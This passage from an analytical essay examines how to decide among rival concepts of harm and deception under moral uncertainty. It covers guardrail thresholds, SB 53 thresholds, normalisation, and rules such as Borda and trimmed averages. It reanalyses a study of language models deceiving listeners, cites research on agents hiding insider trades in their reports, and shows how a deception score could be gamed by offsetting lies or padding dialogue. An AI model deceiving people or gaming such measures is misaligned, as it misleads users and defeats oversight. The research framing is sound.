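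A yes-or-no event also discards severity. The patient in the earlier example is stable at 0.5 on medication, and surgery would either cure them or, with a 60% chance, kill them. Measured as a shortfall from full health, the expected harm is 0.5 for medication and 0.6 for surgery. If the event is "the patient ends up below full health", its probability is 100% with medication and 60% with surgery, so the guardrail favours surgery. If the event is "the patient dies", the probabilities are 0% and 60%, so it favours medication. The guardrail's choice therefore depends on how the event is defined, whereas a harm score compares the treatments by severity as well as probability.

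Later designs still treat harm as a yes-or-no event. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and intervenes if that probability exceeds a threshold. If some interpretations of a policy suggest harm, the Scientist AI can point to the safest option. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) leaves the choice of event to the designers and calls that choice "an important and very difficult normative question". It argues that the event doesn't have to be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system, not the predictor.

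This last design withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with abstaining, by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a doctor will give Treatment 2 if the system answers and nothing if it abstains. With equal credences, answering lowers the average probability of harm from 20% to 15%, so the system answers. On the counterfactual concept alone, answering raises the probability from 0% to 10%. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so the increase is infinite and the system abstains at any threshold. The zero point must therefore still be chosen even when harms are measured on a common scale of probability.

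### Legal thresholds

Some laws set thresholds for both deaths and financial damage. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

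Dividing one threshold by the other gives $20 million per person. An agent unsure whether harm means casualties or financial loss could use this figure as an exchange rate, much as Abel used a theory that included both his values. But the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 paired the same $1 billion with 100 people, which gives $10 million per person.

The law doesn't use $20 million per person as an exchange rate. An incident that injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, although the combined harm would be $1.7 billion at that rate. The law also puts a disaster that kills a million people in the same category as one that seriously injures 51. The thresholds determine which risks developers must plan for, and lawmakers can agree on them without agreeing that 50 deaths are as bad as losing $1 billion.

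The thresholds also don't help with the dispute between the counterfactual and causal concepts. Both count deaths, but they disagree about which deaths an action causes, and so about how to read "materially contribute".

### When a shared scale isn't enough

Jennifer Carr argues in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* that finding a common scale solves only the "easy problem". The hard problem concerns theories that don't give precise numbers. At the extreme, a theory might only rank options from best to worst, so it has no numbers to average. Assigning numbers to the ranks would misrepresent the theory, and reducing every theory to a ranking would discard the information about size that the others contain.

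Carr doubts that theories that only rank options are credible. Such a theory can rank giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it can't represent the bombing as *much* worse. Carr thinks it more plausible that theories are imprecise, and represents each theory by a set of scoring functions, called *sharpenings*, that make it precise in different ways.

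The difficulty is then how to combine the sharpenings of different theories. Suppose two harm concepts both count a death as 1, and so share a scale, but leave it vague whether a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death or half as bad. On the first concept, action A seriously injures ten people and action B kills three. On the second, A kills two people and B seriously injures ten. The table gives the expected harms with equal credence in each concept.

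| Injury, first concept | Injury, second concept | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 2 |

If both concepts use the same figure for an injury, A does less harm either way. If the figures can differ, B does less harm in the last row. A widely used rule for imprecise values permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening, so including that row makes B permissible. The common scale doesn't determine whether to include that row.

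One response is to use only the highest and lowest scores on each theory, which makes pairing unnecessary. Carr objects that this discards too much information. Suppose someone is torn between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant, and both have the same highest and lowest scores. A $1 discount makes the Taiwanese restaurant better than it was, but may not make it better than the Indian one. A rule that uses only the highest and lowest scores can't represent that difference.

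Another response is to include every pairing. Carr replies that two theories can share a vague value, and that making it precise in one should then make it precise in the other. If both concepts mean the same thing by "serious injury", the injuries above are an example, and the last two rows should be removed. If the vagueness comes from unrelated ideas, it is harder to say which pairings to include.

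Carr is willing to accept that only some pairings are legitimate, but sees two remaining problems. It is unclear what the pairings correspond to in morality, and an agent may not know which ones to include, even though one extra pairing can make a forbidden act permissible.

### Doing without theories

Carr's preferred solution extends an earlier proposal in *Normative Uncertainty Without Theories* (2020). The agent doesn't divide its credence among theories. It considers hypotheses about how good or bad an option really is, such as "this is fine", "this is wrong but not evil" and "this is monstrous". If λ stands for each value the option might have, its expected value is

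Σ credence(the option's true value is λ) × λ.

The agent defines the hypotheses in relation to one another, so it doesn't have to discover how they compare. The same approach handles imprecision, since "this is imprecisely bad" and "this is imprecisely bad but definitely worse than that" are different hypotheses. Carr considers the reply that defenders of theories might get the same result by distinguishing theories more finely. They would then need to distinguish theories with identical sets of scores, which Carr thinks is a drawback. Carr describes the advantage as conceptual, and anyone comfortable with pairings could use the same mathematics.

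Aboodi accepts that the calculation works once all the hypotheses share a unit, but asks what justifies giving them a common one. He imagines Extani, who can't decide whether to follow W. D. Ross or Peter Singer on eating fish, and then discovers that each philosopher recommended maximising a particular function. Extani no longer has to think about theories, but he has no reason to assume that the two functions use the same unit. Inti's comparison is justified because she builds both hypotheses from her own intuitions with one unit in mind, and it would be just as justified if she called them theories. On this view, where the hypotheses come from matters more than whether they are theories.

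*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives another reason to think that theories can't be avoided. The paper grants that real people usually have credences in particular claims, such as that eating meat is permissible. But it argues that judging how bad an act is if such a claim is true requires averaging over all the complete theories on which the claim is true, so comparing complete theories remains the more basic question.

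A developer choosing between the counterfactual and causal concepts starts in Extani's position, with two functions from two research groups. The case of the poisoned patient brings the developer closer to Inti's position if the developer judges that her death is equally bad whichever definition is right. Someone who thinks counterfactual harm is graver would judge differently and get a different rate, and neither Carr's method nor Aboodi's reply shows which judgement is correct.

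## Five measures of deception applied to the same conversations

A developer who wants an AI system to avoid deceiving people also has several definitions of deception to choose from and no agreed unit. *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies five measures of deception to the same kinds of conversation and reports the average scores. We can use those averages to check how much the choice of scale matters on real data.

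### How each measure works

In each conversation, a speaker who may or may not deceive talks to a listener about a fixed set of facts, such as whether a house has a garage. Language models act as the speaker, the listener and the judge.

| Measure | What the judge model assesses | Raw range |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Whether the speaker means to deceive with each reply | 0 to 1 (share of replies) |
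| Deception rating | How deceptive each reply is | 1 to 5 |
| Falsehood count | Whether each reply gives deliberately false information | 0 to 1 (share of replies) |
| Deceptive regret | How far each reply moves the listener's beliefs | About 0 to 2.5 in the house task |
| Belief misalignment | Whether the listener ends up further from the truth | About −1 to 0.5 in the house task |

Belief misalignment is the measure that Abdulhai and colleagues propose. If the listener is wrong about e₀ facts at the start and eₙ facts after the speaker's n replies, the score is

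(eₙ − e₀)/n.

With k facts, it lies between −k/n and k/n. A negative score means that the listener ended up better informed.

The measures can give nearly opposite scores to the same conversation. In one of the study's examples, a buyer starts wrong on two of five facts about a house. The seller answers truthfully, and after three replies the buyer has all five right. Belief misalignment is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67, close to the most honest score in the usual range. But the buyer's beliefs changed on two facts after the first reply, three after the second and one after the third, so deceptive regret is 2, close to the most deceptive score.

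In another example, a charity worker says nothing false but avoids mentioning that the charity has yet to help 100 children. The deception count is 0, but belief misalignment is 0.25 because the donor ends up wrong about four facts instead of two.

A score of zero had a clearer meaning in the original definition of deceptive regret. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) defined deceptive regret as how much worse the listener does than if they had acted on their prior beliefs. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the explanation is clear.) The speaker is deceptive if the score is positive, neutral if it is zero, and altruistic if it is negative. If the listener's reward is having accurate beliefs, the honest seller counts as altruistic. In the later example, a score of zero means only that the listener's beliefs didn't change.

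### Four tasks and their average scores

The researchers generated about 24,000 conversations across four tasks. In House Showing, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. In Nutrition, a nutritionist recommends ways to have more energy. In Charity, a charity worker asks a person to donate some or all of a $2 bonus. In Deal or No Deal, two agents divide up books, hats and balls, and neither knows how much the other values each item. The speakers were models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, which are far behind today's best models.

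Twenty people then rated 60 of the conversations (15 from each task) on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The table gives each measure's average score, rescaled between 0 and 1, and its correlation with the human ratings.

| | Deception count | Deception rating | Falsehood count | Deceptive regret | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Showing | 0.364 | 0.525 | 0.389 | 0.301 | 0.419 |
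| Nutrition | 0.124 | 0.443 | 0.185 | 0.391 | 0.412 |
| Charity | 0.170 | 0.272 | 0.167 | 0.327 | 0.512 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.398 | 0.392 | 0.362 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.672 | 0.584 | 0.609 | 0.738 | 0.788 |

Abdulhai and colleagues rely on belief misalignment because it has the highest correlation, and conclude that deception is most frequent in Charity and least frequent in Deal or No Deal. Deception is highest in Deal or No Deal on three of the other measures, and in House Showing on the deception rating.

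Mixing measures can also mislead readers. The study's summary reports that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns, and that models trained on human feedback still deceive at a rate of 43%. The two figures seem to come from different measures, so the apparent increase may not be real. The average deception count in the table is 0.26, while the 43% appears to be a belief misalignment score. On belief misalignment alone, by our arithmetic, the six models trained on human feedback or tuned similarly average 0.41, and the other two average 0.43.

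### Ranking the tasks on three scales

We calculated how an agent would rank the four tasks if it could take on any of them, expected to behave as these models did, and had a credence of 0.2 in each measure. We did this on three scales. The first is the study's own 0–1 scale. The second uses range normalisation, with each measure's lowest task average set to 0. The third uses variance normalisation, with each measure's mean over the four tasks set to 0. The study does not include these calculations.

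| | Average, 0–1 scale | Average, range | Average, variance | Highest, 0–1 scale | Highest, range | Highest, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Showing | 0.400 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.525 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Nutrition | 0.311 | 0.42 | −0.25 | 0.443 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Charity | 0.290 | 0.29 | −0.52 | 0.512 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.404 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.471 | 1 | 1.12 |

An agent that averages gets the same order on all three scales, from most to least deceptive: Deal or No Deal, House Showing, Nutrition and Charity. Using belief misalignment alone, the study instead concluded that Charity was the most deceptive and Deal or No Deal the least.

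Under the worst-case rule, House Showing is the most deceptive task on the 0–1 scale, because its deception rating is 0.525. After variance normalisation, Charity is the most deceptive, because its belief misalignment is 1.58 standard deviations above the mean. After range normalisation, House Showing, Charity and Deal or No Deal tie at 1.

Range normalisation with the lowest score set to 0 generally produces such ties under the worst-case rule, because any option that some measure ranks worst gets the maximum score, however small the gap and however well the option does on the other measures. Charity gets a 1 for belief misalignment, although two measures rank it as the least deceptive task, so it ties with Deal or No Deal, which gets a 1 on three measures. Nutrition's deceptive regret is 0.391, and if it were 0.392, the same as Deal or No Deal's, all four tasks would tie.

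The worst-case rule gives a more consistent choice of task, because Nutrition has the lowest maximum on all three scales. An agent that averages would choose Charity.

That agreement depends on setting each measure's mean to 0, as we did for the variance column. If we keep the study's zero and only divide by the standard deviation, the highest scores are 9.84 for Deal or No Deal, 9.82 for Nutrition, 9.45 for Charity and 7.74 for House Showing. The worst-case rule then picks House Showing, the task it ranked as most deceptive on the 0–1 scale. The order under averaging doesn't change.

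The result also depends on whether we measure the spread over tasks or over conversations. The four task averages for deceptive regret have a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the deception count, so variance normalisation gives a difference of 0.1 in regret three times the weight of the same difference in the deception count. But the standard deviations that the study reports within each task are much larger, from 0.08 to 0.27. If they describe individual conversations, the spread over all conversations is about 0.22 for both measures, which gives them almost equal weight. With each measure's mean still set to 0, the worst-case rule then ranks Deal or No Deal as the most deceptive task.

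The consistent order that averaging produces depends on the agent having equal credence in all five measures. Suppose the agent instead gives belief misalignment a higher credence and divides the rest evenly among the other four. Charity becomes the most deceptive task once the credence in belief misalignment exceeds 63% on the 0–1 scale, 49% after range normalisation or 45% after variance normalisation. At a credence of 50%, the agent ranks House Showing as most deceptive on the 0–1 scale, but Charity after either normalisation.

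Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much. Deal or No Deal leads House Showing by only 0.004 on the 0–1 scale. Even with thousands of conversations per task, a standard deviation of about 0.2 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.004 in the difference between two task averages on one measure, which is four times the gap in regret that kept Nutrition out of the tie. With only four tasks, adding or removing one could also change every normalised score.

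### Where "nobody was misled" falls

Belief misalignment can be negative, but the published scores lie between 0 and 1. The appendix that Abdulhai and colleagues cite for details gives another form of the formula but doesn't explain how they rescaled the scores, so we have to consider the likely methods.

If the rescaling used the theoretical limits of −k/n and k/n, a conversation that leaves the listener as mistaken as before scores 0.5. If it used the usual range in House Showing, −1 to 0.5, that conversation scores 1/1.5 = 0.67. The House Showing average of 0.419 is below both scores, so the typical seller left the buyer better informed in either case. With the theoretical limits, the averages for Nutrition and Deal or No Deal are also below the neutral point, and only Charity's, at 0.512, is above it.

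The project's website suggests another reading. It describes belief misalignment as the discrepancy between the listener's beliefs and the true state of the world, and a score of 43% as being that far "away from the truth". On this reading, 0 means that the listener is right about everything. This fits one of the study's examples, in which a customer who ends up wrong about three of a laptop's five features gets a score of 0.6. But then no single score would mean that nobody was misled. A speaker who says nothing to a listener who is already wrong about two facts in five would score 0.4.

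This difference affects the worst-case rule. If 0.5 is the neutral point for belief misalignment, we should subtract 0.5 from its scores before comparing them with measures on which 0 means "no deception". Charity's highest score then falls from 0.512 to 0.327, which is its regret score, and Charity moves from the second most deceptive task to the least deceptive.

Measures with the same range can still have different units. *When Agents Collude* (2026) tests whether AI agents trade on inside information, hide this in their reports, and keep up the deception when questioned. Suppose an agent makes such a trade in 40 of 100 runs, hides it in 20 of those 40, and keeps up the deception in 10 of those 20. The rates are 40%, 50% and 50%, because each is a share of the previous group. The paper also reports each behaviour as a share of all runs, which here would be 40%, 20% and 10%, to put them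 "on the same scale". This makes the frequencies comparable, but it doesn't show whether a persistent lie is as bad as an illegal trade.

### What the human ratings can settle

An agent might weight each measure by its correlation with the human ratings. Dividing the five correlations by their total gives similar weights, from 0.17 for the deception rating to 0.23 for belief misalignment. On the 0–1 scale, the weighted averages are 0.400 for Deal or No Deal, 0.395 for House Showing, 0.315 for Nutrition and 0.301 for Charity, so the order stays the same.

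At most, these weights can stand in for credences. They can't set the unit or the zero, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change a correlation. Multiplying every belief misalignment score by 100, for example, would leave its correlation at 0.788. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) illustrates this with skinfold calipers, which measure a double layer of fat. The full readings and the halved readings have a correlation of 1, but they can't be mixed in one data set. StatProofBook, an online collection of proofs, gives the general result.

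Treating the correlations as credences is doubtful too. A correlation of 0.788 isn't a 78.8% chance that a definition is right, and several measures can all have high correlations because they overlap. Bland and Altman point out that a correlation depends on how varied the sample is, so a different selection of conversations could give different weights. If we treat the 60 conversations as independent, a rough 95% interval for belief misalignment runs from 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the figures for deceptive regret and the deception count.

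Regression does give an exchange rate, because it estimates how many points on the human rating scale correspond to one unit of each measure. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* used it to combine regret about the listener's results with regret about the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. Fifty people rated conversations from three situations. In the housing situation, the correlation with their ratings was 0.34 for regret about results, 0.67 for regret about beliefs and 0.70 for the combination. The combination also had a stronger correlation than either part in the other two situations.

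If a developer regressed the ratings on one measure at a time, each slope would be

r × (standard deviation of the ratings) / (standard deviation of the measure),

where r is the correlation. Converting scores with these slopes is the same as variance normalisation over the rated conversations, with the correlations as weights. Regressing on all the measures together would also allow for their overlap.

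Either way, the exchange rate best predicts what people call deceptive. It is a good choice for a developer who thinks that ordinary judgement defines deception, but that developer is no longer unsure which of the five measures is right, because they have replaced all five with a sixth, the regression formula. Like other ratings of severity, the human ratings don't show how bad a unit of belief misalignment would be if that measure were right.

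### Language models as judges

All five measures depend on a language model's judgement, and for two of them the model must also estimate what the listener believes. The deception count requires a judgement about the speaker's intent. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, rejects definitions limited to intentional falsehoods because a transcript doesn't reveal intent. It instead counts material misrepresentation, which can include omissions.

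Researchers now test judge models more strictly. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two people labelled 60 items. A judge model passed if it scored at least 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and if people rejected no more than 15% of the lies it reported. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.916 out of 1 against human labels. That judge is given the speaker's reasoning and answer, and it reports deception only if there is evidence of an attempt to mislead. High agreement therefore shows only that a judge applies one definition well, which leaves open whether the definition is right.

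A judge's errors can also change a measure's influence. If a judge gets 10% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong in each direction, the gaps between tasks shrink by 20%, and the measure has less effect on the average. Variance normalisation would widen the gaps again, but it would also widen gaps that are small because the tasks really are alike.

### Training a model against one measure

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a penalty when training a small Llama model on House Showing with reinforcement learning. The trained model's belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. They describe this as a 77.6% reduction in deception without a significant loss of performance. The task reward did fall, from 0.53 to 0.40, although both figures have standard deviations above 0.2. Ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations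 reduced belief misalignment less, to 0.25, but kept the task reward at 0.52.

Moving the zero point changes the percentage reduction but not the drop of 0.38. If a score of 0.5 means that nobody was misled, the two models are at −0.01 and −0.39. In that case, the first left buyers slightly better informed on average and the second left them much better informed, so a 77.6% reduction in deception has no clear meaning.

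A different measure would have penalised different behaviour. A penalty based on either the falsehood count or the deception count would leave the charity worker's omissions unpunished, though for the deception count this may depend on the judge used here. A penalty based on deceptive regret, as the researchers calculate it in their example, would punish the honest seller for correcting the buyer's mistakes, and a model could avoid it by saying nothing informative.

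Belief misalignment handles those cases better, but a speaker can offset a lie with unrelated truths. Suppose a buyer is wrong about two facts, and the seller corrects both but falsely claims that the house has a backyard, which is what the buyer cares about most. Over four replies, belief misalignment is (1 − 2)/4 = −0.25, which is better than the 0 a seller would get by leaving the buyer's beliefs unchanged. Because the formula divides by the number of replies, a seller who has misled the buyer overall can also halve the score by chatting for twice as long. The falsehood count would include the lie about the backyard, but the study reports only belief misalignment and task reward for the trained models.

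## Decision rules that need less comparison between concepts

A developer may find no shared case to anchor on and may also distrust normalisation. Nothing then connects the units of the rival harm concepts, but each concept still ranks the options and scores them on its own scale. Several decision rules are designed to use only these rankings and scores.

### Dominance

One option *dominates* another if it is no worse under every concept and better under at least one. An agent that rejects dominated options uses only each concept's ranking of the options, so stretching or shifting one concept's scale makes no difference. When both treatments are in stock, the doctor can choose by this rule alone. Treatment 1 has harm scores of 0 on the counterfactual concept and 0.16 on the causal one. Treatment 2 scores 0.10 and 0.20, and no treatment scores 0 and 0.46, so Treatment 1 dominates both.

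Once Treatment 1 runs out, the two concepts disagree and dominance permits either remaining option.

The more concepts an agent takes seriously, the more often they disagree about how to rank two options. If concepts ranked options independently, two concepts would agree about half of all pairs, but five would agree about only one pair in sixteen. Real concepts overlap, though that may not help much. Abdulhai and colleagues scored four conversation tasks on five measures of deception, and in all six pairs of tasks at least one measure disagrees with the others. For example, Nutrition scores as less deceptive than Deal or No Deal on four measures but 0.05 higher on belief misalignment, which is enough to block the comparison.

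### Following the favourite and counting ranks

Under *My Favourite Theory*, the agent follows the theory they find most credible. Under a similar rule, *My Favourite Option*, the agent chooses the option most likely to be right. The agent can apply either rule without knowing how large any theory's scores are.

MacAskill and colleagues reject both rules because of a case about a judge called Julia. She is confident that the defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict him, acquit him or order a retrial, which would probably avoid a riot. Her credence is 35% in a utilitarian theory, 34% in common-sense morality and 31% in a duty-based theory. Under both rules she should convict, because the utilitarian theory ranks that first. Yet every theory ranks the retrial first or second, and two of the three rank a conviction last.

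They prefer the *Borda rule*, which comes from voting theory. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent weights these scores by their credence in each theory and adds them up.

| | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory (35%) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Common-sense morality (34%) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Duty-based theory (31%) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
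| Weighted total | −0.60 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for theories that only rank options, and think Kant's ethics may be such a theory. Kant holds that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help someone, but it may make no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger.

They would also use the rule to handle theories that treat some acts as infinitely wrong. Averaging fails with such theories because an agent will always have some tiny credence in a theory that makes a given option infinitely wrong and in another that makes it infinitely right, so the option's expected value is undefined. If these theories only rank options, the agent's credence in them limits their influence.

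Counting ranks has its own problem, since adding an irrelevant option can change the decision. Suppose a doctor has 60% credence in the counterfactual concept and must choose between no treatment and Treatment 2. With only these two options, the doctor follows the more credible concept and withholds the drug. If we add an inferior drug that ranks just below Treatment 2 on both concepts, giving no treatment falls from second place to third on the causal concept. Its total is now 0.4, compared with 0.8 for Treatment 2, so the doctor gives Treatment 2.

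The more familiar complaint is that these rules ignore the stakes. A doctor with 51% credence in the counterfactual concept withholds Treatment 2 whether the causal score for doing so is 0.21 or 0.99. Defenders of My Favourite Theory have a good reply. The complaint assumes that more is at stake on the causal concept than on the counterfactual one, and there is no such fact if the two scales can't be compared.

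### A plan that is worse on every concept

Gustafsson, who defended the rule with Torpman in 2014, accepts that reply in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) but gives up the rule because of a new objection. This objection does not depend on comparing scores across theories. Restated for harm, it is as follows.

An agent has equal credence in two harm concepts, X and Y. It is about to read an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%, but it doesn't yet know which. It will then choose between a bold action and a cautious one.

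| Concept the argument supports | Action | Harm on X | Harm on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Bold | 0 | 4 |
| X | Cautious | 1 | 1 |
| Y | Bold | 4 | 0 |
| Y | Cautious | 1 | 1 |

Whichever way the argument goes, the bold action will be best according to the agent's favourite concept. Suppose that X is right. There is a 60% chance that the argument supports X, in which case the bold action does no harm, and a 40% chance that it supports Y, in which case the harm is 4. The expected harm is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for always being cautious. The figures are the same if Y is right. The agent can therefore see in advance that its plan is worse than always being cautious on both concepts, which is what dominance was supposed to rule out.

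Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer version, where a separate random event, rather than the concept the argument supports, determines which actions are available. My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, and range and variance normalisation within each decision also fail the test, because with two options they all pick the one that ranks higher under the more credible concept.

An agent could avoid the trap by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then have to ignore the new moral argument when acting, and asks why the choice made when planning should take priority. Normalising over all the plans available at the start also avoids the trap, but the right action then depends on options that the agent can no longer take.

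No rule that avoids comparison seems likely to do better. Without a common scale, the agent knows only that two concepts disagree about each choice and that one is slightly more credible, so it seems to have no option but to follow that one.

An exchange rate does solve the problem, even if someone picked it arbitrarily, as long as it stays the same throughout. Suppose a unit of harm on Y is worth r units on X and the agent averages. If r is between 0.5 and 2, the agent is cautious in both cases. If r is above 2, it is bold only when the argument supports Y, and if r is below 0.5, only when the argument supports X. No rate makes it bold in both cases.

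Gustafsson concludes that averaging may be the best approach despite being arbitrary, and doubts that the arbitrariness can be removed. Even if all theories used one universal scale, an agent would have to divide its credence between, say, utilitarianism and a version in which everything matters twice as much. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally. Gustafsson also leaves open the possibility that a rational agent would be certain of one moral theory. That would remove the problem, but it is little help to anyone who isn't certain.

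This argument gives developers who have given up on finding the true exchange rate a reason to choose one anyway. It is strongest for a system that will make many connected decisions while its credences change. A single decision involves no plan that could be dominated, so an arbitrary rate does not have this advantage over the Borda rule in that case.

### Separate limits

Safety rules often set a separate limit for each kind of harm, and an agent could set one for each concept of harm. It would reject any action that exceeds a limit and choose among the rest on other grounds. Someone who changes a concept's unit will convert its limit too, so the rule appears to need no exchange rate between concepts.

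The result for no treatment (scores of 0 and 0.40) and Treatment 2 (0.10 and 0.20) depends entirely on where the limits are.

| | Causal limit 0.25 | Causal limit 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual limit 0.05 | Neither allowed | Only no treatment allowed |
| Counterfactual limit 0.15 | Only Treatment 2 allowed | Both allowed |

One way to choose between these four cells is to ask what a convinced supporter of each concept would tolerate, which requires no comparison between concepts. But supporters of one concept may be stricter people than supporters of the other, and the agent cannot correct for that. If both supporters' limits are strict, the doctor may also have no permitted option, even though one of the two things must happen.

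When no option meets both limits, which leaves the cell empty, the doctor could choose the option that exceeds its limits by the smallest proportion. This still requires a comparison between the concepts, because the ratio of the limits acts as an exchange rate whenever the limits conflict. Suppose the causal limit is 0.05 and the counterfactual limit is 0.25. Withholding the drug reaches 1.6 times the causal limit and Treatment 2 reaches twice the counterfactual limit, so the doctor withholds the drug. This is the worst-case rule with an exchange rate of 0.25/0.05 = 5.

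### Trimmed averages

Szabo and colleagues propose a rule to counter fanaticism, the problem that the near-absolutist theory about lying illustrated. The rule uses trimming, a standard statistical remedy for outliers. For each action, the agent ranks the theories by the score they give it. The agent then removes theories from the top, stopping before their combined credence exceeds a chosen share of the total, does the same from the bottom, and averages the remaining scores.

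In the firefighting example, a duty-based theory with 1% credence made the robot go to the room on the right. With a trim of 10%, the robot ignores that theory and goes left, as the utilitarian theory recommends. Trimming as much as possible gives the *median*, the score with at most half of the credence above it and at most half below.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at level k if, for any initial set of theories and actions, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking. They prove that averaging and the worst-case rule are fanatical at every level, however small. A trimmed average is fanatical only at levels above the trim, and the median isn't fanatical at any level below a half. But under the median, a theory with more than half of the credence determines the whole ranking, however high the stakes are according to the other theories.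 Szabo and colleagues suspect that a moderate trim is best.

None of this reduces the need for comparison. Szabo and colleagues assume that all theories already share a zero and a unit. Trimming relies on both, because the agent can't put scores from different theories in order unless it can tell which is higher. An example with three harm concepts, in which the agent trims up to 20% from each end, shows what happens when the unit is arbitrary.

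| | Concept 1 (20%) | Concept 2 (40%) | Concept 3 (40%) | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Second action | 7 | 0 | 8 | 4.6 |

Concept 1 gives the first action its highest score, so the agent drops that concept and averages 0 and 8. For the second action, Concept 1's score is in the middle, so the agent keeps it. The agent therefore prefers the first action, even though the second dominates it. If we halve Concept 1's unit, the agent drops nothing and the averages become 4.2 and 3.9, so it prefers the second action. If we double the unit, the agent drops Concept 1 for both actions and they tie at 4.0.

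The rule violates dominance because it removes whole concepts. The agent can prevent this by removing exactly 20% of the credence from each end, splitting a concept where necessary, which gives averages of 5.3 and 5.0. The revised rule still depends on the unit.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that fanaticism calls for a special rule. A tiny probability of an infinitely good heaven causes the same problem for an agent with no moral doubts, and they expect the same solution to work in both cases. They may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory solution yet, and a developer may need some protection until then. Trimming provides some, but it risks discarding the one concept that correctly identified a disaster.

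### Credences that vary with the action

*Accounting for Context* goes further by giving each action its own set of credences. The firefighting robot is now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The room on the left holds scarce insulin that might save dozens of diabetics, and the room on the right holds an unconscious patient. The robot forecasts poorly and has little time, so it should put less trust in a theory when the theory's verdict on an action depends on forecasts.

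The robot starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that follows moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. Act utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, where higher is better. The second theory scores the left room 4 by calculation and the right room 3 by a rule about saving lives. The robot multiplies each credence by a reliability factor, which is 1 for the rule and 0.1 for everything else, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

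| | Act utilitarianism | Rules first | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 × 0.60 | 4 × 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Right room | 0 × 0.13 | 3 × 0.87 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room above the right, but the robot goes right. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which says that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking should too. The paper proves that a broad class of rules can violate the principle too.

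It defends the result as a version of Simpson's paradox. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a larger share of its male applicants than of its female ones, although most of its largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women tended to apply to the more selective departments, and this difference in weights between the groups made the overall figures misleading. The robot's overall average also reverses the order because the weights differ between the rooms. But people who learn of the Berkeley figures usually trust the departmental rates instead, and the same reasoning would send the robot left.

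Separate credences also make the problem of scales worse, because a constant added to one theory's scores no longer cancels out. Subtracting 1 from both of the rules-first theory's scores changes the averages to 1.8 for the left room and 1.74 for the right, which reverses the robot's choice. An agent that adjusts credences in this way therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit. It is safer to represent poor forecasts by lowering each theory's estimate of what the insulin will achieve and leaving its credence unchanged. If both theories still ranked the left room first, the average would too.

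### A range of exchange rates

If the concepts are roughly comparable, the agent can follow Sen and reject an option only if another is better at every exchange rate within a range. If the range contains a single rate, this rule is the same as ordinary averaging. If it includes every positive rate, the rule rejects almost only dominated options.

If one counterfactual unit equals k causal units and the two concepts have equal credence, the expected harms are as follows.

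| k | No treatment | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

If the agent is confident that k is between 1 and 1.5, it should give Treatment 2, which is better at both ends of the range and so everywhere in between. If the range is 1 to 3, the agent may give either treatment, because the order reverses at 2. An agent that is unsure which method to trust would have to include both the rate of 1 from the case of the poisoned patient and the rate of 3 from range normalisation with both treatments in stock. The worst-case rule, whose threshold is 4, still selects Treatment 2 throughout this wider range.

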